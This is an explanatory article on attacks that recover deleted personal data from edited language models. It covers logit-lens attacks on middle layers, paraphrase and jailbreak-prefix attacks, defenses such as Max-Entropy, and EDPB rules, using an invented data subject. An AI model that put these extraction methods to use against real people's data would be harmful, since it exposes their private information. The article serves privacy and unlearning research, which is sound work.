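# Extraction attacks that recover personal data from edited language models

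## Memorized personal data, model editing and what counts as recovery

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, many copied from the web, by adjusting billions of numbers (the weights) until the model gives a high probability to the text that comes next. Some of those documents contain people's email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. A model that can reproduce such a string has memorized it.

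A developer could remove one person's data from a finished model by deleting it from the training documents and retraining, but doing this for every request is very expensive. Model editing is a cheaper alternative. The developer changes a small, chosen part of the weights so that the model stops producing something specific, here a piece of personal data called the target. The model is called the original model before the change and the edited model after it. An extraction attack is any procedure for recovering the target. Because a fair number of these attacks work, it is unclear whether an edit removes the data or only stops the model from producing it when someone asks in the usual way.

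From here on, the example is an invented person named Joan Pellworth. Her email address is joan.pellworth@example.org, and her nine-digit identity number is 000-52-7316. Both appeared in the training documents, and she has asked the developer to delete them.

### How a model comes to reproduce an address

Language models memorize facts as a side effect of learning to predict text. Suppose Pellworth's address is in her email signature, and replies and forwards have copied the signature into hundreds of training messages. Each copy adjusts the weights to make the address more likely after her name, because that lowers the training error. After enough copies, the model can produce the address when given only the text before it.

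An email address that a model writes may be invented. Models easily learn the format and fill it with made-up names, so a count of email-like strings reveals little about leakage. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) checked generated addresses against training data. They used seven small, older models trained on The Pile, a public text collection that includes a processed copy of roughly half a million emails from the energy company Enron. They listed the 86,689 email addresses that occur in both the original Enron emails and The Pile's copy, and did the same for 27,262 phone numbers. Then they gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, 5,000 prompts containing only an email header with the sender, recipient and subject lines left empty. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 4,963 distinct strings in the form of an email address, 374 of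 which were on the list.

About 7.5% of the email-like strings were verified leaks. A second test gave a smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, prompts such as "please send an email to". The share was lower, with 27 verified addresses among 1,632 strings. This test repeated the setting of Zeng and colleagues, who had reported 245 addresses. Makhlouf and colleagues added the check against the training data.

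Their verified count misses real addresses leaked from elsewhere in The Pile, and it includes some addresses that the model may not have memorized. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model can assemble one from a name. Makhlouf and colleagues count these as leaks because a real person's contact detail comes out either way. That is reasonable if the concern is harm, but less helpful for judging a deletion. Pellworth's address follows the same kind of pattern, and a model that had never seen it might write it when given her name. Her identity number has no such pattern. It is one of a billion possible nine-digit strings, so twenty blind guesses would have about a 1 in 50 million chance of including it.

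Addresses repeated more often in the training data are much more likely to be recovered. Across all their runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occur once and 1,191 of the 4,422 (27%) that occur fifty times or more. The recovery rate hardly changes between 1 and 13 occurrences, then rises steeply. Recovery also increases with model size. In a family of models that differ only in size, the blank header yielded 6 verified addresses from the model with 160 million weights and 263 from the one with 1.4 billion.

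I would not read the low rate for rare addresses as reassuring, though.

The blank-header test collects whatever the model outputs, while the attacks on edited models target one named person. A prompt that already contains Pellworth's name provides far more context than a blank header does.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Pellworth's identity number might become four or five of them. Each token becomes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. The running total after a given layer is called the hidden state.

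A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the hidden state at "address is" can reflect the name that came before. The feed-forward part then works on each position alone. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, write it as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = FF_2\,\sigma(FF_1 x)$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $FF_1$ and $FF_2$ are matrices of weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. One can read this as a lookup. The first matrix compares the incoming vector with many stored patterns (the keys), and each pattern that matches causes the second matrix to add a corresponding vector (the value) to the hidden state. On this view "Joan Pellworth" works as a key, and what comes back includes a push towards her address. The picture simplifies, since a single fact usually draws on several layers, but editing methods rely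 on it.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Because all layers add to the same running total, applying this matrix to the hidden state from a middle layer also gives meaningful scores. This technique is called the logit lens.

### Three ways to edit

Developers more often train a model to refuse requests for sensitive information than edit the model to remove it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, argue that a model that refuses may still hold the information, which anyone with the weights could then extract. They favor deleting it directly from the weights and adapted existing editing methods to do so.

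ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It changes the second feed-forward matrix, $W$, in one layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of network, sets out the steps. The editor runs the model on a prompt about Pellworth and records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of her name; this is the key, $k_*$. Next the editor searches, by gradient descent, for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the desired answer. ROME's designers wanted to replace one fact with another, but for a deletion the editor can look for a $v_*$ that makes the target improbable. The last step adds a correction to $W$, which Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, write as

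$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and its inverse reduces the correction $\Delta W$ along directions common among those keys, so other lookups change little. The correction has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers times a single row.

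MEMIT does the same for many facts at once. It stacks the keys of all the facts into a matrix $K$ and the required output changes into a matrix $R$, then solves for one joint correction, $\Delta W = RK^{\top}(C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$. Here $C$ protects the associations the layer already holds, while the terms in $K$ make the new keys retrieve the new values. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes the method as computing a target hidden state for the end of a range of layers, with each layer in the range supplying an equal share of the remaining gap.

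Another approach is to switch off privacy neurons, the feed-forward neurons that contribute strongly to a memorized string. A neuron here is one column of $FF_2$ together with its activation, the number that multiplies it. The layer's output is the sum of all columns, each multiplied by its activation, so each column's contribution to the string can be estimated separately. A standard method raises one activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the effect on the target's probability. Ashuach and colleagues use a method that needs less computation: they take the neurons with the highest activations on the prompt, then pick those whose column, multiplied by the final vocabulary matrix, ranks the target's tokens highly. To switch a neuron off, the developer fixes its activation at zero, so its column adds nothing on any prompt. The risk is that the same column also helps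 the model produce other people's addresses, perhaps everyone's at example.org.

### Who attacks, and with how many guesses

An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. Every user of a commercial chatbot has this access, as did the attacker in the blank-header test. An attacker with white-box access has the edited weights and can run the model privately, read its hidden states and train it further. Once a developer publishes the weights, everyone has white-box access.

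Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who has the weights from both before and after the edit. The original model still contains the deleted data, but the attacker has to know what to ask for. Comparing the two sets of weights can point to Pellworth as the person whose data the developer deleted, and the attacker can then prompt the original model for it. This scenario is realistic because when a developer releases a model and later releases an edited version, anyone who kept the first download can have both.

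Attackers also differ in what they know about the target. Patil and colleagues assume an attacker who has the question ("Joan Pellworth's identity number is") but not the exact text that preceded the answer in training. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't have the question but starts with a list of candidate names and a list of candidate phrasings, each of which includes the correct one.

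An attack may return several guesses. Patil and colleagues call the number of guesses the attack budget, $B$, and count an attack as successful if the target is anywhere in the candidate set. They give three reasons for not insisting on a single correct guess:

- The attacker may be able to check guesses, as with password attempts. A thief who needs Pellworth's identity number to get into an account can try several.
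- The attacker may not need to know which guess is right. Someone who wants to harass her can write to all twenty candidate addresses.
- The person checking may be Pellworth herself, or a regulator. She knows her number, and if a method reliably puts it in a list of twenty, she has good grounds to say that the developer has not deleted it.

For $N$ deleted items, where $y_i$ is the target and $C_i$ the candidate set for item $i$, the measure is

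$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the target is in the set and 0 otherwise, so the result is the share of targets the attack recovers. If a developer deletes 50 numbers and an attack with $B = 20$ lists the right one for 6 of them, attack success is 12%.

An attack success rate should be reported with its budget $B$, because a larger candidate list can only help the attacker, and any attack succeeds with a large enough list. A developer could also bring the rate to zero by wrecking the model, so Patil and colleagues aim to minimize attack success plus a penalty for damage. They measure damage as lost accuracy on random facts and on facts close to the deleted one. The second measure tests specificity, which is how far the edit leaves similar but untargeted data intact. They report attack success and damage separately,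 because the right weight for the penalty depends on how harmful a leak would be in a given application.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose the edit has worked in the ordinary sense, and the model no longer completes "Joan Pellworth's email address is" with her address. The edit may have deleted the address completely, since a model that had never seen it might respond the same way. But the edit may also have changed only the last step of producing the answer. The address may still score highly in a middle layer, or be the second most likely answer, which a single reply would not reveal.

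ROME's formula also shows how another prompt can get around the edit. For a key $k$ other than the edited one, the correction has the strength

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

relative to its full effect. This equals 1 when $k = k_*$ and shrinks as the two keys diverge. A prompt that leads to the address without her name, say through her job title and employer, may produce a quite different key and receive hardly any of the correction.

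We therefore need a standard for how a model without the data would behave under attack. The natural standard is a reference model retrained on the same documents with the target left out. An edit removes the target if no attack recovers it from the edited model better than from the reference model. An edit suppresses the target if the edited model no longer outputs it, but some attack still recovers it better than from the reference model.

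Comparing the edited model with a reference model matters most for data that people can guess. Suppose an attack on the edited model lists 30 of 100 deleted email addresses. If the same attack lists 29 on the reference model, because most of the addresses follow from the names, the result is little evidence of suppression. The attack would recover almost no random identity numbers from the reference model, so recovering even a handful from the edited model would be strong evidence of suppression. A reference model is therefore less necessary for random data, which is useful because few researchers can afford to train one, though one experiment on postcodes does include one.

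Suppression is easier to establish than removal, because a single attack that beats the reference is enough. Removal means that no possible attack would beat the reference, so failed attacks make it more plausible but cannot prove it.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. Whether a trained model counts as anonymous therefore matters to its developer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body responsible for ensuring that the regulation is applied consistently, addressed this question at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to produce it. A model is anonymous only if, for every person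 in the training data, both the likelihood that someone extracts their data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as its outputs, and it notes that measures aimed at outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. Its opinion also recognizes that a publicly available model may need tougher testing than one only employees can reach. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only, and the same limit applies to any claim that data has been removed, including by editing.

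Two later drafts, both of July 2026, go further. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for comment until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), describe a test very close to the retrained reference model. To find out whether an inference about a person relies on that person's records, one can produce the data or model twice, with and without those records, and see whether the inference works only when they are included. The draft is stricter than Patil and colleagues about when an uncertain guess counts as a success. In one example, an inference yields the correct salary of one employee in a large organization, but the EDPB does not treat this as a successful identification because nobody can tell which employee's salary it is. A list of twenty identity numbers might not count either, for the same reason,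 unless the attacker has some way to check them.

None of this settles what a developer owes Pellworth when she asks for erasure, since the anonymisation draft expressly leaves those rules aside. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which come closer to her situation, acknowledge that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. For especially sensitive categories, such as health data, they call for output filters and continued monitoring, and say that unlearning may replace filters or retraining if its algorithms can one day guarantee deletion.

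## Reading deleted answers from the middle layers of GPT-J

Patil and colleagues deleted facts from GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT, then read the model's middle layers to find out whether the deleted answers survived in the hidden states. After a standard ROME edit, twenty guesses from those layers included the deleted answer for about 38% of the facts. The researchers knew of no earlier attack on the hidden states of a model edited to delete information. The facts were public ones, such as which country a university is in, so the results are only indirect evidence about personal data.

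### How the logit lens works

The logit lens shows what a model would output if it stopped after a given layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the effect of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer adds to it. The model's scores for the next token therefore depend on $h_\ell$ plus everything that the remaining layers add:

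$$\text{scores} = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and $W_U$ is the final vocabulary matrix. The logit lens drops the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

Let $D^{(\ell)}$ stand for the probabilities that softmax gives from these scores.

An attacker runs a prompt through the model, saves the hidden state at the prompt's last token after each layer, and applies the formula to each saved vector. GPT-J has 28 layers, so a single prompt yields 28 ranked lists of tokens, and the attacker doesn't have to train anything to get them.

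Patil and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", after an edit to delete the answer "Spain". In one middle layer, "Spain" is the fourth most likely token. It then rises to second, behind "Madrid", and falls to third. At the output, it is no longer among the top four, and "the" is the most likely token.

The lens works because layers tend to refine a prediction gradually, but a model may store that prediction in a form that the final matrix can't decode. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions from the lens before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. The lens works well on GPT-J, as one of the results below shows.

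### Two ways to choose the guesses

The Head Projection attack takes the $k$ most likely tokens from each layer in a chosen set $L$ and pools them:

$$C = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\big(D^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The attack's budget is $B = k|L|$, the number of tokens per layer times the number of layers. Some tokens appear in several layers, so the list of distinct guesses is often shorter than $B$.

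The Probability Delta attack looks at changes between neighboring layers. A deleted answer that appears in the middle of the model and is gone by the end must rise at some point and fall at another, so the attack collects the tokens whose probabilities rise or fall the most:

$$C = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\big(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\big) \cup \text{bottom-}k\big(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\big)$$

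Suppose Joan Pellworth works in Leeds, and the developer has edited the model to output the word "dummy" after "Joan Pellworth works in the city of". The logit lens might give these (invented) probabilities, with every other token lower and steadier:

| Token | Layer 17 | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| London | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
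| the | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| dummy | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

Head Projection with $k = 1$ on layers 17 to 19 returns "the", "Leeds" and "dummy". These three guesses include the correct answer, "Leeds", even though the model would almost never output it. Probability Delta also finds "Leeds", because its probability rises more than any other token's between layers 17 and 18 (by 0.27) and falls the most between layers 18 and 19 (by 0.09).

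Patil and colleagues chose the layers and the value of $k$ on 100 separate facts. For GPT-J with $B = 20$, Head Projection worked best with the top four tokens from layers 17 to 21. Probability Delta worked best with the two largest rises in each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23), so the tuned version doesn't use the falls.

### The facts and the edits

The facts came from CounterFact, a collection of prompts with factual completions, and zsRE, a collection of short questions and answers derived from Wikipedia. Patil and colleagues kept only facts that had a single-token answer and that GPT-J could already answer, meaning that its reply contained the answer and it gave the answer a probability of at least 2%. This left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE.

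They deleted one fact at a time and attacked the model after each deletion. ROME changed layer 6, and MEMIT changed layers 5 to 7. They checked that each edit had worked in the ordinary sense with a rewrite score, which is the fraction of the intended change in probability that the edit achieved. If the aim is to lower the answer's probability from $p$ to zero, and the edited model gives it $p^*$, the score is $1 - p^*/p$. With ROME on CounterFact, the score was about 99% or higher for every objective.

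Single-token public facts make it easy to check whether a list contains the answer, but they differ from Pellworth's data in two important ways.

First, they are easier to guess. A model never trained on text about the Autonomous University of Madrid could still put "Spain" in a list of twenty tokens, because the name contains "Madrid". Patil and colleagues had no retrained reference model to measure how often this happens.

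Second, an email address or identity number takes several tokens. Suppose Pellworth's number takes four, and an attacker gets twenty candidates for each token. That makes 160,000 combinations, far beyond a budget of twenty. If each list had an independent 38% chance of containing its correct token, all four lists would do so about 2% of the time. Patil and colleagues note that an attacker could apply the lens token by token, or use it to rank a set of plausible answers, but they tried neither. Ashuach and colleagues later tested the defenses described below on email addresses and identity numbers.

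### What the attacks recovered

ROME and MEMIT determine how the weights change. The developer also has to choose an objective, which defines what the edited model should do with the prompt. Patil and colleagues took three from earlier work, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the true answer:

- **Empty Response** maximizes the probability of a harmless string $d$, that is $p(d \mid x)$. They tried "dummy" and "I don't know".
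- **Fact Erasure** minimizes the probability of the true answer, $p(y \mid x)$.
- **Error Injection** maximizes the probability of a false answer, $p(y^* \mid x)$. Nobody would want this in a real deletion, but it is the usual test for editing methods.

Empty Response is closest to what developers do when they train a model to refuse. With ROME on CounterFact and "dummy" as the string, Head Projection recovered 37% of the answers and Probability Delta 38%. With a single guess, Probability Delta was right 18% of the time. Allowing more than twenty guesses made little difference. Both attacks recovered more of the answers, about 55%, with the more natural string "I don't know".

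Attacks recovered fewer answers after Fact Erasure (22% and 25%), but accuracy on neighboring facts (those with the same relation and the same answer) fell by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for Empty Response. The highest recovery rate for Empty Response came with MEMIT on zsRE, where Head Projection recovered 89% of the answers.

Error Injection gave the oddest result. After ROME replaced the true answers in CounterFact with false ones, the two attacks recovered the true answers 99.2% and 99.8% of the time. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains this.

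In the appendix, Patil and colleagues also tried constrained fine-tuning, which is ordinary training with a limit on how far each weight may move. With two of the objectives, these edits failed, with rewrite scores close to zero. Head Projection recovered about 99% of the answers from these practically unedited models. The attack therefore recovers roughly 99% of answers when nothing has been deleted, and Error Injection seems to have changed the output while leaving the middle layers as readable as before.

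One possible reason is that the false answer is usually the same kind of thing as the true one. If the edit replaces Spain with France, the model still has to predict a country, and "Spain" can still rank high. The word "dummy" moves the prediction away from countries. But this can't be the full explanation, because Head Projection recovered only 21% with the same false-answer objective when ROME was used on zsRE.

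Comparing the 38% with the 99% shows that editing with ROME and Empty Response hides most answers from the lens, including many that were readable before. With MEMIT on zsRE, however, the attack did almost as well as it would on an unedited model, assuming that the unedited rate on zsRE is similar.

### Why the answer reappears after the edited layer

ROME edits layer 6, and the Head Projection attack reads layers 17 to 21, so the attack cannot be reading the answer before the edit takes effect. Some later part of the model must restore the answer, or the edit must let part of it through.

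Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found a mechanism that could be responsible. They used ROME and MEMIT to replace facts in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, then added text mentioning the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", before the prompt. The edited model often returned to the old answer.

At the last token of the subject's name, where these methods make their change, the logit lens ranked the new answer above the old one throughout the earlier layers, so the edit had held there. But in later layers, some attention modules added the old answer to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Xie and colleagues traced the old answer to particular attention heads and directions in their output matrices. ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward weights, so anything that attention stores survives the edit.

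This is suggestive for GPT-J but not conclusive. The prompts contained the old answer, so copying may explain some of the effect. An attacker who doesn't know the answer also couldn't write such prompts.

### Defenses that also edit the middle layers

If the answer is readable in the middle layers, the developer can include those layers in the editing objective. Patil and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. Both edit only the weights that ROME or MEMIT normally edits, but they optimize the edit for its effect on the logit lens at layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28.

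The Head Projection defense pushes the answer out of the top $k$ tokens at each of these layers. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \max\big(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_k + m\big)$$

where $D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the answer's probability at layer $\ell$, $D^{(\ell)}_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token, and $m$ is a safety margin. The penalty is zero once the answer is at least $m$ below the $k$-th token.

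The Max-Entropy defense makes the whole list uninformative. It maximizes the average entropy of the distributions:

$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{y \in V} D^{(\ell)}_y \log D^{(\ell)}_y$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each would then have a probability of 0.002%, and the answer would not stand out.

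The table gives the percentage of answers recovered from GPT-J with $B = 20$, first by Head Projection and then by Probability Delta.

| Objective | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 36.8 / 37.7 | 67.1 / 72.6 | 36.8 / 59.1 | 88.6 / 88.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 22.2 / 25.4 | 39.2 / 46.2 | 41.4 / 43.8 | 42.5 / 42.1 |
| Error Injection | 99.2 / 99.8 | 98.6 / 98.8 | 20.7 / 45.1 | 89.7 / 80.6 |
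| Head Projection defense | 4.4 / 20.3 | 19.4 / 38.3 | 31.3 / 56.8 | 53.5 / 72.5 |
| Max-Entropy defense | 1.7 / 2.4 | 34.2 / 39.0 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 39.9 / 38.1 |

Max-Entropy works very well against both attacks when used with ROME, but with MEMIT it leaves 34% to 40% of the answers readable, only slightly better than Fact Erasure.

The Head Projection defense is less reliable. On CounterFact with ROME, it limits the Head Projection attack to a 4.4% success rate, but the Probability Delta attack, which it was not designed to stop, succeeds 20.3% of the time. The defense's objective limits the answer's probability at each layer, but not how much that probability rises between layers. For example, if the fourth most likely token at layer 18 has a probability of 0.05 and the margin is 0.01, the answer incurs no penalty at 0.04. But if the answer's probability was only 0.001 at layer 17, it has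 risen by 0.039, which may well be one of the two largest rises at that layer. Max-Entropy avoids this problem because no token's probability can rise much in a flat distribution.

Patil and colleagues present Probability Delta as a test of how well the defenses work against unforeseen attacks. The test is fairly mild because the defenses cover every layer that the attack reads. Patil and colleagues also report only one set of attack layers per model, so it is unclear how much an attacker would gain by choosing new layers after seeing the defense.

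Results vary on other models. Patil and colleagues tested Max-Entropy with ROME on GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, and found that Head Projection recovered 6.3% of the deleted answers and Probability Delta recovered 41.4%. On Llama-2-7B, both attacks recovered less than 5%, but accuracy on neighboring facts fell by 17 points.

Max-Entropy does some extra damage on GPT-J too, raising the loss on neighboring facts from 3.8 points under Empty Response to 6.3. The paper describes a reduction in attack success from 38% to 2.4% "without further damaging model knowledge". That is true relative to Fact Erasure, but the 38% comes from Empty Response. Max-Entropy also does nothing to stop rephrased questions, which still recovered 28% of the answers.

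### Why edits spread over several layers may leak more

MEMIT leaks more than ROME in most of these comparisons. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make the answer easier to recover, or that MEMIT may make weaker edits, as its rewrite score with Empty Response on CounterFact was 87.5%, compared with 99.6% for ROME, and it did less damage to neighboring facts.

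In GPT2-XL, the rewrite scores for Empty Response were nearly equal (99.7% for ROME and 99.95% for MEMIT), but Head Projection recovered 28% of the answers after ROME and 87% after MEMIT. A weaker effect on the output therefore can't explain the difference.

MEMIT's edit could still be weaker inside the model. ROME closes the whole gap $r$ between the current and the desired output of the edited layer. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula closes only part of it:

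$$\Delta W k_* = \frac{a}{1+a}\,r, \qquad a = k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$$

The fraction is always below 1. If $a = 9$, for example, the last edited layer closes 90% of the gap. That may be enough to change the output while leaving a trace of the old answer for later layers to amplify. This would explain both the high rewrite score and the leak, but the explanation remains a hypothesis because Patil and colleagues did not measure the gap. One could test it directly by strengthening MEMIT's edits until the hidden states match ROME's and then repeating the attack.

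An edit's depth seems to matter as well as its spread. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits at different layers of a multilingual model. Edits at layer 30 left the unwanted knowledge about as readable as before, while those at layer 2 damaged the model's representations of other languages. Edits at layers 9 and 16 reduced what the logit lens could recover to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi.

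### What a clean reading can miss

The logit lens reads hidden states through one fixed matrix, so it may not detect an answer that is present in another form. The near-zero readings in the paper on multilingual models therefore don't confirm removal, although the paper treats them as confirmation.

Belrose and colleagues demonstrated this on unedited models. Their tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer:

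$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They trained the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to make the reading at layer $\ell$ match the model's final output as closely as possible. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the trained reading gave sensible predictions from early layers where the plain logit lens had not.

This matters most for the two defenses above, which optimize the logit lens reading directly. They might hide the answer from that lens without removing it from the hidden state. An attacker who has the original model could train a tuned lens on that model and apply the lens to the edited one. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so the lens would probably still work after a small edit. Patil and colleagues didn't try this attack.

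*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports logit lens attacks at every layer of models trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The attacks failed at all layers in one family of models but recovered knowledge from the middle layers of another. Further training on a small number of related samples restored the knowledge in these models, so it could still be present even when the attacks failed at every layer.

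### Models that take images

Some language models also accept images, so an attacker could show one a photograph of Pellworth's house and ask for the street name. In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier experiment to LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that accepts images.

Their dataset, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 items, each with an image, a question and an answer. One question is what kind of habitat the image shows, and the answer is "Forest". As in the earlier experiment, each answer is a single token that the model gave correctly before the deletion, and the dataset was not built from personal data. For each deletion, they made a rank-one change to a feed-forward matrix in layer 7, much as ROME does, but they found the change by fine-tuning instead of using a formula.

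They also added a new white-box attack that uses second differences. It ranks tokens by how sharply their rise or fall changes from one pair of layers to the next:

$$\big(D^{(\ell+2)} - D^{(\ell+1)}\big) - \big(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\big)$$

In the invented example, "Leeds" first rises by 0.27 and then falls by 0.09, so its second difference is −0.36, the largest in magnitude of the four tokens. In the experiments, the attack recovered fewer answers than Probability Delta under all six objectives, perhaps because taking differences twice makes the answer less distinct.

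The black-box attacks varied the image, the question or both. The hardest images were new scenes with the same answer, which an image generator produced from a description of the original image. The hardest questions began with a jailbreak prompt, a sentence stating that the model has vast knowledge of the topic. The table shows the percentage of answers recovered with $B = 20$ under three of the objectives.

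| Objective | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Second difference | New image | New question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | 30.0 | 29.6 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| Max-Entropy defense | 18.5 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 30.4 | 40.2 | 43.1 |
| Head Projection defense | 3.6 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 15.7 |

Patil, Sung and colleagues conclude that changing both image and question is more effective than changing either alone, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. For the hardest questions under Fact Erasure, they report 46.3% in a separate comparison by difficulty but 39.0% in their main results. The higher figure would put the question-only attack slightly ahead of the combined one. Under Empty Response, the two figures for the hardest questions differ even more, at 79% and 34%.

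Head Projection was the best defense overall, whereas Max-Entropy was the best on GPT-J with ROME. Here, too, the strength of the edits may be part of the reason, since the rewrite score was 99.9% for Head Projection and 88.3% for Max-Entropy. Head Projection also lowered accuracy on similar images by only 0.7 points, compared with 12 for Max-Entropy. However, Patil, Sung and colleagues note that Head Projection is sensitive to its settings, so another developer might not get the same protection without careful tuning.

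LLaVA has a small network, the projector, that converts image features into vectors for the language model. When the Head Projection defense was applied to the projector instead of the language model, the combined attack recovered 57.3% of the answers instead of 15.7%. The answers are probably stored mostly in the language model's own layers, which editing the projector does not change. After Fact Erasure, a 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA leaked less than the 7-billion-weight one, but two sizes and one objective are not enough to establish a trend.

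## Asking the same question in other forms

An attacker who can't read a model's hidden layers can still rephrase the question. When Patil and colleagues tried this on GPT-J, the deleted answer appeared among twenty sampled replies for 29% of facts deleted with ROME and 49% of those deleted with MEMIT. Other researchers have since recovered old answers by splitting the same words into unusual tokens, putting extra text before the question, or asking in another language.

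### Why an edit can miss other wordings

Suppose the developer uses ROME to change the model's reply to "Joan Pellworth's email address is". The edit has less effect the more a prompt's key differs from the edited key. Because tokens can't attend to later tokens, the key at the last token of her name depends only on the name and any text before it.

The question "What is the email address of Joan Pellworth?" has six words before the name, so its key will differ. The key also changes if the attacker misspells the name or uses a nickname.

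The prompt "Joan Pellworth can be reached by email at" starts with the name, so its key is identical to the one used in the edit, and the edited matrix returns exactly the replacement vector $v_*$. But the editor chose $v_*$ for its effect on one prompt. Later layers combine $v_*$ with the words after the name, so a prompt with different words there may still produce her address.

### Machine-made paraphrases

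The rephrasing attack is black-box. Patil and colleagues used an existing paraphrasing model to make four versions of each prompt, then sampled five replies to each version from the edited model, for a budget of $B = 4 \times 5 = 20$ replies per original prompt.

Sampling several replies can reveal an answer that an edit has made unlikely but not removed. An answer that appears in 5% of replies will appear at least once in twenty independent replies about 64% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

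The researchers gave the paraphrasing model the whole sentence, including the answer. They kept the versions that ended with the answer and cut off the last word, so each prompt stops exactly where the answer belongs, which may help the attack a little. An attacker who doesn't know the answer couldn't use this method and would have to write such prompts by hand or accept less convenient ones.

The table shows the percentage of answers that the attack recovered from GPT-J. The last row is a defense against this attack.

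| Objective | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 29.0 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 29.3 |
| Fact Erasure | 22.8 | 34.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 |
| Error Injection | 20.1 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 32.6 |
| Input Rephrasing defense | 29.3 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 27.8 |

For comparison, the rephrasing attack recovered 76% of the CounterFact answers from models that constrained fine-tuning had left practically unedited. A ROME edit with Empty Response therefore blocks more than half of what the attack would otherwise recover.

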